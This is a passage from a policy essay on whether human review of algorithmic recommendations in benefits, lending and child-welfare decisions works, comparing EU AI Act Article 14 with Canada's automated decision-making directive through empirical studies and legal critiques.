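- She overrides right ones. If she reverses one recommendation in five at random, she corrects 20 errors but spoils 180 of the 900 correct recommendations. The office now makes 260 errors.
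- She overrides unevenly between groups. Suppose the 100 errors are all wrong refusals, half of them for immigrants and half for citizens. If she corrects 40 of the citizens' refusals and 10 of the immigrants', she has halved the number of errors, but 40 of the remaining 50 now fall on immigrants.

Automation bias mainly leads people to accept wrong recommendations. An officer without it could still do a lot of harm by overriding recommendations too often or for the wrong people.

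### People with software against software alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to compare the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary), which researchers usually consider small.

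This is a demanding comparison, because software can improve an officer's decisions even when the two together do worse than the software alone. Suppose an officer working alone decides 70 of 100 claims correctly, the software alone decides 85 correctly, and the officer using the software decides 80 correctly. An agency deciding whether to give its officers the software will be pleased with 80, but one deciding whether to keep the officers may not be.

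Results also differed greatly between tasks. Combinations of people and AI often fell short when the task was to make a decision and showed more promise in creative work, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the three researchers work. Combinations were also more likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI on its own. Both findings are discouraging for benefits offices and lenders, which make decisions and often buy software because they expect it to outperform their staff at some part of the job.

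The meta-analysis doesn't refute Article 14, though, because the article's oversight is meant to reduce risks to people, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that. An officer who wrongly reverses a few minor recommendations but stops one that would have left a disabled claimant without income might lower average accuracy and still be worth having.

### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

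The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in two countries (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The team first needed applicants whose real performance it could measure. In February 2023 it had 528 members of the public do two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300 when invested, and chose how much to repay the lender. The average applicant solved 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

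The researchers then trained two kinds of model on these results. A "generic" model used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. That summer, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had actually done. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair model's advice and 477 had the generic model's.

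| | Lending: average repaid on a loan of 100 | Hiring: average number of sums solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Always following the generic model | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Always following the fair model | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals who worked alone did no better than picking applicants at random, and the software's advice didn't improve their results. They would have earned more by always following it. The table probably overstates the software's performance, because the team tested the models on the same 528 people it had used to train them. But the professionals chose so poorly that even a smaller advantage would have made the software worth following.

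The professionals mostly didn't follow the software's advice. When it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, when chance would have produced 50 per cent. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit that ran the project, reported in an early account that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A companion paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That seems to describe their behaviour accurately, although many of them may also have found little useful information in either the profiles or the grades.

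The professionals freely ignored the software's advice, but the small influence it had pushed their choices towards the model's bias. The generic model graded men and Germans higher, and professionals who used it chose Italians less often than those who worked alone. The result for gender is less clear. Professionals working alone favoured women, and this preference disappeared with the fair model. For the generic model, the report's summary describes a new bias against women, but its main analysis describes only a weaker bias against men, which reversed among male professionals.

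German professionals who used the fair model still preferred German applicants, even though the model ignored nationality. Across the experiment, people's own preferences influenced their choices about as much with the software as without it.

The researchers had told each group what kind of model it was using, and had warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as often as the others followed the fair model, and rated it just as fair. The professionals also could not describe their own behaviour accurately, since those who reported relying on the software were no more likely than the rest to have followed its advice. An agency that surveys its officers on how critically they use a tool may therefore learn very little.

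### Advice that fits what the officer already thinks

A reviewer may follow the software's advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert.

The first experiment, with 605 participants, found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. This suggests that people aren't more likely to follow bad advice just because a computer produced it. It doesn't show that participants resisted bad advice, because they could have followed both sources too readily.

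The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. So even if the algorithm were equally accurate for both groups, minority teachers would be worse off, because human reviewers would more often accept wrong predictions of poor performance about them.

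The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants, and this pattern did not appear. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to review more evenly, though nobody knows how long the effect of a scandal lasts. Alternatively, civil servants may never have been as prone to selective use as the participants in the second experiment.

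*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers can catch faulty recommendations when their intuition is sound, but if it is prejudiced, they will follow biased recommendations that match it and reject fair ones that don't.

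Judges have also overridden risk-score recommendations unevenly in real cases. Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges receive a score for each defendant's risk. When the score was low or moderate, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the courts adopted the scores, even though a judge made the decision in every case.

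### The call workers who corrected the score

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the children involved. The worker then decided whether to send someone to investigate. If a child scored 18 or more for risk of removal from home, the tool flagged the call, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

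The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where the family's file contained something else, and had therefore displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and checked whether the workers had followed the wrong ones. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the launch.

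The workers did use the tool. They had investigated 58 per cent of the highest-risk cases before it arrived and investigated 71 per cent afterwards. But they often departed from it when it was wrong:

- Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest.
- When a call should have been flagged, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.
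- Workers investigated 66 per cent of all flagged calls, but 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

Impressively, many workers did not close dangerous cases even when a score that was too low gave them an excuse to. Later events suggest that they were right. In the same 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led the county to provide services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

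The workers were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They still investigated more than half of the calls flagged by mistake, and outside the top band they showed no clear tendency to correct an inflated score. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because the "correct" score is only what the tool would have calculated from the right inputs, and a child with a score of 17 can be in danger too. But one would also expect this pattern from people who fear missing an abused child more than making an unnecessary visit.

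Bushway and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in Maryland's courts, in cases where human error had produced the wrong recommended sentence. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh. In both places, reviewers corrected mistakes in one direction better than in the other. A benefits officer whose manager worries about fraud might similarly catch wrong approvals but let wrong refusals through.

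Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the hotline data with more robust statistical methods, in a paper with the same main title. They found a slight tendency towards automation bias on flagged calls, where disagreeing required the supervisor's approval, but overrides were appropriate in most cases. They also found no sign that workers overrode the tool differently across racial or income groups, unlike in the Kentucky courts, where overriding was uneven. The gaps between groups were about the same as before the launch, and substantially smaller than they would have been if the county had let the tool decide alone.

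### Why the hotline did better

De-Arteaga and colleagues had only records of past decisions, so they could not vary the working conditions to see which ones mattered. Based on their analysis and conversations with county staff, they suggest that access to the original records, time to inspect them, experience of deciding without a score, and the freedom to disagree were important. Comparing their study with the Joint Research Centre's experiment helps to show which of these conditions made a difference.

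| | Hiring and lending experiment | Child-welfare hotline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the reviewer could see | the same facts that the software used | the call itself and the family's full records |
| What the software got wrong | patterns across many applicants | individual inputs that contradicted the records |
| Reviewer's experience | professionals, but facing an artificial task | trained to screen the same kind of call without a score |
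| Freedom to disagree | complete | complete, except that closing a flagged call needed approval |

The most important difference seems to be whether people had information that the software lacked. The experimenters deliberately limited the models to facts that the professionals could also see. This made the comparison fair, but a professional who disagreed could only weigh the same six facts differently, and software usually does that better. A call worker, by contrast, had heard the caller's voice and could look up the family's history, even when the tool wrongly recorded no earlier contact with the agency.

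The kind of error probably mattered as well, because a missing record leaves a visible contradiction in one family's file, while a badly designed model may leave none. If a disability tool ignores a neurologist's letter, the officer can catch the error by opening the letter. But if the tool gives slightly too much weight to part-time work on every claim, each recommendation will look reasonable in its own file, and only an analysis of hundreds of claims would reveal the problem. The hotline study is therefore good evidence that people can catch malfunctions, but much weaker evidence that they can catch a biased design.

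The freedom to disagree seems necessary but doesn't do much by itself. Professionals in the experiment could freely reject any recommendation, and they rejected many without choosing better applicants. At the hotline, workers showed some automation bias only in the one place where disagreeing took extra effort. Officers will probably agree with the software more often if their agency makes them justify every departure from it but never asks why they agreed.

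Experience may be the hardest advantage to preserve. The county's workers had learned to read raw records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would perform as well, but they could not answer this with their data. An office that has used a recommendation tool for ten years might have few people left who ever decided claims without it.

Whether a tool explained its scores doesn't seem to account for the difference. The hotline tool showed only a score, whereas the professionals in Italy and Germany saw how each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. De-Arteaga and colleagues speculate that a list of the hotline tool's inputs might have exposed the zeros, or might have persuaded workers not to open the records.

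The task also matters. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, research on automation bias has mostly used tasks with an answer that people could in principle discover, such as whether an engine is on fire, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts, such as whether a student will do well. Disability claims involve both kinds of question. An officer can check whether the software counted the same wage payment twice, but on the day she decides, she cannot verify whether a claimant will be able to work next year. Her review is worth more on the first question, so an agency could direct more of her time to it.

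People and AI have also done well together in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors, which cancelled out when the researchers combined their answers. An officer reviewing a recommendation is in a different position. Pooling works best when the judgments are independent, and an officer who has already seen "refuse" on her screen may find it hard to reach an independent judgment. Recording a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation would bring officers closer to the study's arrangement, especially if their disagreements with the software went to a colleague.

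### Remedies that pull against each other

An officer who accepts wrong recommendations needs evidence to check them against and enough time to check. For the applicant with multiple sclerosis, the officer needs to be able to open the neurologist's letter with one click from the score. Planting errors, as AESIA recommends, would then show whether officers use the evidence and time they have.

An officer who overrides correct recommendations needs to learn how her decisions turn out. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals after their experiment, who complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the software's, had been correct. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A sensible starting point would be to ask the officer to justify an override with information the software didn't use, such as "The letter explains why she stopped working,"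 rather than just "The score seems low."

To find uneven overriding, the office has to compare final decisions between groups. A single file can't reveal the pattern, and a review of one officer's overrides misses the wrong recommendations that she accepted. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend testing the fairness of outcomes after people have intervened, in addition to testing the software beforehand. The later test is needed because a vendor's fairness test can't detect prejudice that enters after the software has made its recommendation. However, the office may not have the data it needs. For example, an agency that doesn't record ethnicity can't compare outcomes by ethnicity.

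These remedies can work against one another. Requiring a supervisor's approval for each override discourages careless overrides but also makes the software's errors harder to correct. An agency therefore needs to know which failure it has before choosing a remedy. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, didn't need another warning against trusting software too much.

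Interview participants also generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair and were reluctant to challenge their organisation's norms, a problem that training is unlikely to solve. For example, a loan officer might notice that the software marks down foreign applicants and assume that the bank wants this.

### From experiments to caseloads

Experiments leave out much of what helps people review decisions in a real office. The professionals in Italy and Germany never met an applicant, had no files to consult and earned about five euros on average. Those who attended the follow-up workshops found the set-up relevant to their jobs but questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. A loan officer who can phone applicants about a gap in their income should do better than the experiment suggests.

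Experiments also leave out much of what makes review fail. A caseworker with a backlog has harder cases and less time for each than a participant choosing 12 times between two short profiles, so over-reliance is more likely. Participants also know that someone is studying their decisions, whereas an officer approving her sixtieth file of the day may reasonably assume that nobody will look at it again. The low rate of agreement in the Joint Research Centre's experiment therefore does not guarantee that a busy lender would also ignore its software.

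The hotline study avoids these problems because it recorded real decisions about families. But it covers only one county, which was unusually open about its mistake. A less careful agency might have had worse review and no published study of it.

More recent fieldwork suggests that officials' attention also depends on the score they see. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If benefits officers did the same, showing them a wrong score of 41 out of 100 might do little harm. But the benefits tool converts both 41 and 3 into "refuse", so the two recommendations look equally certain. A vendor could reduce this risk by showing borderline scores without a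 recommendation.

Most of this evidence concerns software that produces scores or grades. The Joint Research Centre used random forests, a standard method that combines many simple decision trees, and the studies in the meta-analysis appeared before July 2023. AI has since become much more capable, and officials increasingly have language models that can read a whole file and write a reasoned recommendation. The older results can't show how well people review such recommendations.

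In the meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI alone. There are fewer such tasks each year, so human review may add less over time. An officer may still add something if she has evidence that the model lacks, but she may lose that advantage if the same model also summarises the medical file for her. If the model misses the neurologist's letter, both the recommendation and the summary will leave it out, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. The call workers in Allegheny County caught their tool's mistakes partly because they could still see the original records.

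## Do the rules secure the form of oversight without its substance?

The rules largely secure the form of oversight without its substance. Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, a department complies at the higher impact levels by having an officer make the final decision, however little thought she gives it. The AI Act demands more, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But nobody has to show, before the software starts affecting real claims, that the staff of a particular office catch errors. Critics are right about that gap, but some also argue that human review hardly ever works, which is harder to defend.

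### A survey of 41 documents

The fullest version of the criticism is by Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by the role they give the human:

| What the rule does | Documents | Example | His main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
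| Restricts decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the rule by adding a token human |
| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to use the discretion badly |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

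In the third group, the overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for herself. The EU proposal belongs in this group because it was meant to rule out superficial oversight. The 2021 version of the Canadian directive, which Green read, required a human to make the final decision but didn't describe what that person had to do.

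Only 23 of Green's 41 documents are laws or bills, and ten of the 14 in the discretion group concern American risk scores, either in criminal justice or at the Allegheny County hotline. Green also wrongly counts Canada's directive as legislation. These problems do little to weaken his argument, because it depends on what the rules expect of people, not on how many rules there are.

### Can the overseer do what the rule expects?

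Green's first criticism is that people mostly cannot perform the functions these rules give them. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions also change nothing in many of the cases that cause public anger, such as those in courts and child welfare, because a human usually makes the final decision there already. Some of these laws let a person request human review after an automated decision, but this puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know that she can ask.

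For the other two groups, he relies on research showing that people are poor at judging when software is wrong, as most of the experiments in the previous section also found. He adds a structural reason to expect this. An agency buys software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

Green's conclusion is too strong. In one study, the Allegheny hotline workers corrected many of their tool's errors, but he gives that study half a sentence before turning to contrary evidence. A more defensible claim is that people often fail at oversight under the conditions agencies give them, which agencies can change. Green partly accepts this, since he says how far oversight can be improved is an open empirical question and thinks it promising to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

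Defenders of automated tools often point out, correctly, that unaided officials make mistakes too. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, cites research on HART, a system in Durham that predicted reoffending more accurately than experienced police officers. But Green agrees that algorithms can predict better than public servants, and he doesn't want to ban them all. The defenders' point works against someone who would scrap the benefits tool, but it hardly helps to defend human oversight, because the worse officers are at deciding claims, the less reason there is to expect their review to improve the software's answers.

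### Does a weak check do harm?

The second flaw Green identifies is that a useless check makes people accept systems they should reject, and moves the blame for failures from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

Green's main example of false comfort is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, provided that they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it changes none. The court was worried about the quality of the tool, which a judge's discretion does not improve.

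He applies similar reasoning to guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of real review. If staff must keep overriding a tool, he argues, the agency should fix it or stop using it. That seems right for a benefits tool that gets a third of all claims wrong. The argument is less convincing for a tool that handles ordinary claims well but fails on a few rare illnesses, because the agency could reasonably keep the tool and send those claims to an officer.

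Green's causal argument is weak here because he shows that courts, vendors and agencies mention human discretion when they defend their tools, but not that they would have given the tools up without it. Canada's directive lets systems at Levels I and II make decisions without a human, so a reviewer can't be what makes those systems acceptable. Green's explanation is more plausible at Levels III and IV.

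He also argues that good oversight would not make an unjust system just. Someone who opposes police facial recognition because it expands surveillance will not change her mind because officers check the matches carefully, and careful checks may make her campaign harder to win. This argument is weaker for disability benefits, where few people object to the agency assessing claims in the first place.

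### What has changed since 2021

Some of these criticisms concern texts that have since changed. The Commission's proposal required that overseers be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final Article 14 says "properly understand", a standard that a person could meet. The final act also requires deployers to assign competent, trained and supported people to oversight, which the proposal had left to a recital, and it adds the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Green criticized the proposal for banning very few uses of AI. The final act bans more, including predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime.

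The Treasury Board has amended Canada's directive twice since he read it. At the time, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to review it every six months. If the Board adopted the November 2024 draft's rule that humans review recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, the directive now belongs closer to his "meaningful" group.

In 2022 he also found no policy that required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before launch. This observation has held up better, since neither the final AI Act nor the directive's 2023 text explicitly requires such testing.

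### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls the arrangement these critics fear *quasi-automation*, in which a human serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated decision process.

One of his cases is the police officer who searches air passengers. Software combines booking records with other data, such as social media posts, and estimates which passengers are likely to be criminals. In theory the officer may ignore a lead. But a European border guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and police also use the searches to find out whether the software's guesses are any good, so they need to search the people it picks. The officer formally decides each search and is personally liable for mistakes, while the software effectively chooses whom to search. (The evidence here is thin, since Wagner relies partly on conversations with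 people who know the work.)

Facebook's content moderators, another of his cases, had a few seconds to review each post. Software chose which posts they saw, and other software checked their answers for consistency.

He offers seven criteria for telling quasi-automation from real human decision-making. The table sets the two instruments against them:

| Criterion | AI Act | Canada's directive, 2023 text |
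| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for each decision | No explicit rule, though "necessary support" may include time | No rule |
| Qualifications | Competence and training | Training from Level II, with courses from Level III |
| Personal liability (more of it suggests quasi-automation) | Fines fall on organisations | A senior official answers for the system, though individuals can also face consequences |
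| Support | "Necessary support", with no definition | No rule |
| Whether the system serves the person or she adapts to it | The interface must allow effective oversight | No rule |
| Access to all relevant information | Information about the system and its output | Documentation about the system |
| Power to change the result, and regular use of it | Power to override | Human final decision at Levels III and IV |

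The liability criterion reflects the possibility that a person can have more legal responsibility without having more control. If an organisation gives someone heavy liability and little time, she may be there mainly to take the blame.

The last criterion is the least reliable. Wagner thinks an operator who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably lacks real agency, but an officer with an excellent tool would also rarely disagree with it. The time and information an officer has are better evidence, because they show whether she could have found a mistake. Wagner et al. (2025) also usefully ask which options the human has. An officer who can click only "approve" or "refuse" can't ask the claimant for another document, which is the most sensible thing to do with a confusing file.

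On paper, the AI Act does fairly well against this list, apart from time. The directive's 2023 text does much worse. Neither text clearly requires the officer to have the applicant's own file and look at it, although access to the original records seems to have been what made review work in Allegheny County.

The main legal danger in Wagner's article is that an organisation can avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a human. That is a real problem for Article 22 of the GDPR, but much less of one for the AI Act and the Directive, because both still cover a quasi-automated benefits tool. However, their rules may not make the agency using the tool change anything.

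### Who takes the blame?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex system fails, its human operators can absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

She applies this to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the critical water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But the designers had given them misleading information, and managers had tolerated problems with clogged pipes for weeks. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

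Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief and all three companies behind the system blamed the human investigators, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but he hadn't chosen to build an investigation process around such an unreliable tool.

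It is less clear that a benefits officer would be blamed in the same way. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public did not blame the technicians. The accidents became news nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form just after a highly publicised event. Wrong benefit refusals usually come to light slowly, through appeals and complaints, so they resemble the Therac-25 case more than the Detroit one. An officer may be more at risk of blame inside the office, where a manager can find her name on every refusal.

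Elish also writes about mainly American public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. Both instruments place legal responsibility above the officer, which answers part of the second flaw.

A fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate the applicant, and each EU country decides whether and how far regulators can fine its public bodies. AIhub notes that the EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

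Aviation offers a better model for the officer. An EU regulation on reporting aviation safety incidents calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for mistakes in line with their training and experience but can still be punished for gross negligence. Wagner cites it as an alternative to assuming that either the human or the machine must be at fault. In a benefits office, a similar rule would let an officer report that she had approved forty refusals without opening the files because she had a quota to meet. The agency needs to know that, and she won't report it if she could lose her job for doing so.

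Another common defence of human oversight is that a named officer gives the applicant someone to challenge. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) partly supports this, accepting an automated decision in a simple, low-stakes matter, such as an online fishing licence, if the applicant can appeal to a person reasonably soon. But it considers such cases fairly rare, because most administrative decisions need a rationale when they are made.

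This is a good argument for having someone who can give reasons and reverse a mistake, but a weak one for having an officer sign the first decision without reading the file. Putting the first officer's name on the refusal mostly helps the agency if she never had time to read the neurologist's letter. The applicant with multiple sclerosis gains far more from an appeal officer who reads the letter than from knowing who signed the refusal.

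### Article 14 and the gap between vendor and office

Elish's other main case shows why legal scholars worry about how the AI Act divides responsibility. In 2009 an Air France flight from Brazil to France crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how the pilot and the autopilot work together, so if their interaction fails, only the pilot can officially have failed.

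Article 14 could produce the same result. The vendor documents that its screen lets an officer understand and override the tool, and the agency documents that it has trained her and given her authority. Both records can be complete even if nobody has checked whether this officer, with this tool and this caseload, notices a wrong recommendation. Corrêa and colleagues criticised the division of duties on other grounds, but this missing check seems to be its most serious consequence.

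Johann Laux, who later co-wrote the analysis of the act's clause on automation bias, made a related criticism in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He argued that the act addresses overseers' competence but gives little guidance on how to make their oversight effective, and that it doesn't define developers' duties well enough.

A vague legal standard can still work. Levitina describes how the GDPR introduced the idea that human involvement must be "meaningful", and the AI Act uses "effective" in a similar way. Laws often use words like these. An employer can have a duty to keep a workplace reasonably safe without a statute that lists every hazard, because inspectors and courts work out the details over time. Green accepts this in principle. Inspectors and courts have barely begun that work for Article 14 because it doesn't apply yet.

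Supporters of the act can reply that the word "effectively" already rules out token review. This is a persuasive reading of the text, and it answers the criticism that any human reviewer would satisfy the act. That criticism is fair when applied to the directive's 2023 wording.

However, the reply assumes that someone will detect token review. Most vendors assess their own compliance, and the records may not show whether an officer read a file closely or approved it unread. When the law requires effective oversight but does not require anyone to measure its effectiveness, a regulator has to discover the problem afterwards, probably from complaints. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that authorities should judge measures by their results, which would help, but no court has adopted this argument yet.

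### Criticism of the Canadian directive

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has been among the directive's most persistent critics. Her article *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021) examines how it fits into administrative law. In The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*, she criticised the directive's scope, which at the time did not cover tools that departments used internally, such as for hiring, promotion or performance reviews. Scassa had thought this a problem "right from the beginning", and officials reached the same conclusion in a draft review that cited her work.

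The 2023 amendments addressed much of this criticism, though the directive still does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which makes decisions about nearly every adult in the country.

A later article, Scassa (2024), comes closer to the question of substance. It begins with a 1997 Supreme Court of Canada case about whether an African Nova Scotian judge had created a reasonable apprehension of bias by drawing on her own experience to decide a case about a confrontation between a Black youth and a white police officer. The Supreme Court split, and the case produced multiple opinions across three courts. Scassa thinks it shows how difficult it is to identify bias in decisions.

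Senior judges with weeks to think could not agree on whether one colleague was biased, so a benefits officer with a score and ten minutes is unlikely to recognise a biased recommendation. The directive's requirement to test for bias faces the same difficulty, because somebody first has to decide what counts as bias.

McCann's *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* argues that an algorithm has no discretion of its own, but can change the relationships between people so that officials exercise less judgment than the legislature and the public expect of them. In the disability example, suppose the statute leaves it to an officer to judge whether someone can work. If every score below 50 leads to a refusal, whoever chose that threshold has made much of the judgment for her. Canada's rule on final decisions preserves her formal power to decide but doesn't return that judgment to her.

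Others object to the directive's status as an internal policy. Administrative Law Matters' *Accountable Automated Decision-making* distinguishes three ways to make the state account for its automated decisions: legislation, policy obligations such as the directive, and judicial review. A department that breaks the directive answers first to the Treasury Board, not to the person it refused. Cofone (2026) warns in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI* that if Parliament passed new privacy rules for companies without also reforming the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions, Ottawa would hold private firms to stricter duties on automated decisions than its own departments.

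Karanicolas (2019), in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, is more favourable. He calls the transparency provisions "a game-changer" for public debate, but wants a specific procedure for people to complain about biased or otherwise problematic results. The November 2024 draft would require departments to document complaints, which is only part of what he asked for.

His praise suggests Canada's best reply, which is that many of the directive's safeguards don't depend on an attentive officer. The department publishes its impact assessment, tests its data for bias, monitors the results, explains refusals from Level II upwards and tells people how to challenge them. Even if the officer approves the refusal without thinking, the explanation may show the applicant that the tool ignored her neurologist's letter.

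This is the best reply to the charge of false security, because human review is no longer the only reason to trust the system. Green himself credits the directive and the EU proposal for requiring assessments in advance. The same defence applies to the AI Act, which also has rules on data quality, accuracy and risk management. These safeguards mean that less depends on the officer, but they don't show that her review is real. Several of them also help only an applicant who has the energy to appeal, which can be a lot to expect of someone who spends her bad weeks in bed.

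### Proving that oversight works before adoption

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls *institutional oversight* as the main way to regulate government algorithms. People could still review individual decisions, but the agency would have to justify the arrangement first:

1. It checks that the use isn't one that the law should ban outright.
2. It considers how much the decision depends on individual judgment, and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
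3. If people and software will work together, it tests them together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who will use the tool. It adopts the tool only if the evidence suggests that decisions will improve and that people can do the oversight.
4. It publishes its reasons and its plan for monitoring, and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body.

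In the second step, humans should decide alone if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs much judgment. Software can do most of the work if the algorithm is trustworthy and little judgment is needed. In mixed cases, humans decide alone unless research shows that the tool helps. The disability tool that leaves out doctors' letters would fail at this step, so no officer would have to catch its mistakes.

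Part of the reasoning behind this step is out of date. Green assumed that algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances, but language models can now read a neurologist's letter and discuss what it implies for someone's ability to work. This makes the technical case for keeping software away from such decisions weaker than it was in 2022, though the moral case, that a public official should be the one to weigh hardship against the rules, doesn't depend on what the software can do.

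For the fourth step, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting. For national agencies he suggests the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and must justify its final decision in light of them.

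Canada's system already resembles this in outline, with published impact assessments, peer review and senior approval for high-impact systems. It has also improved. Officials at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had criticised the earlier rules because departments didn't have to publish peer reviews or complete them by a particular point. The Secretariat's 2023 text requires departments to publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production.

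The differences are still large. The department scores its own project, and a high score brings stricter requirements but doesn't oblige it to prove that the tool improves decisions. The peer reviewer's checklist doesn't cover how officers respond to recommendations, and nobody outside government has to approve anything. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the 4th Review* (2024), people could comment on the proposed amendments in a survey from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025. The survey gave them some influence over the rules for all systems, but no say in whether a department should use a particular tool.

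AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) would bring the directive closer to Green's first stage. It recommends mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It also calls for continuous monitoring and safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. These requirements would be excessive for software that sorts routine mail, but they seem reasonable for a tool that can leave someone without an income.

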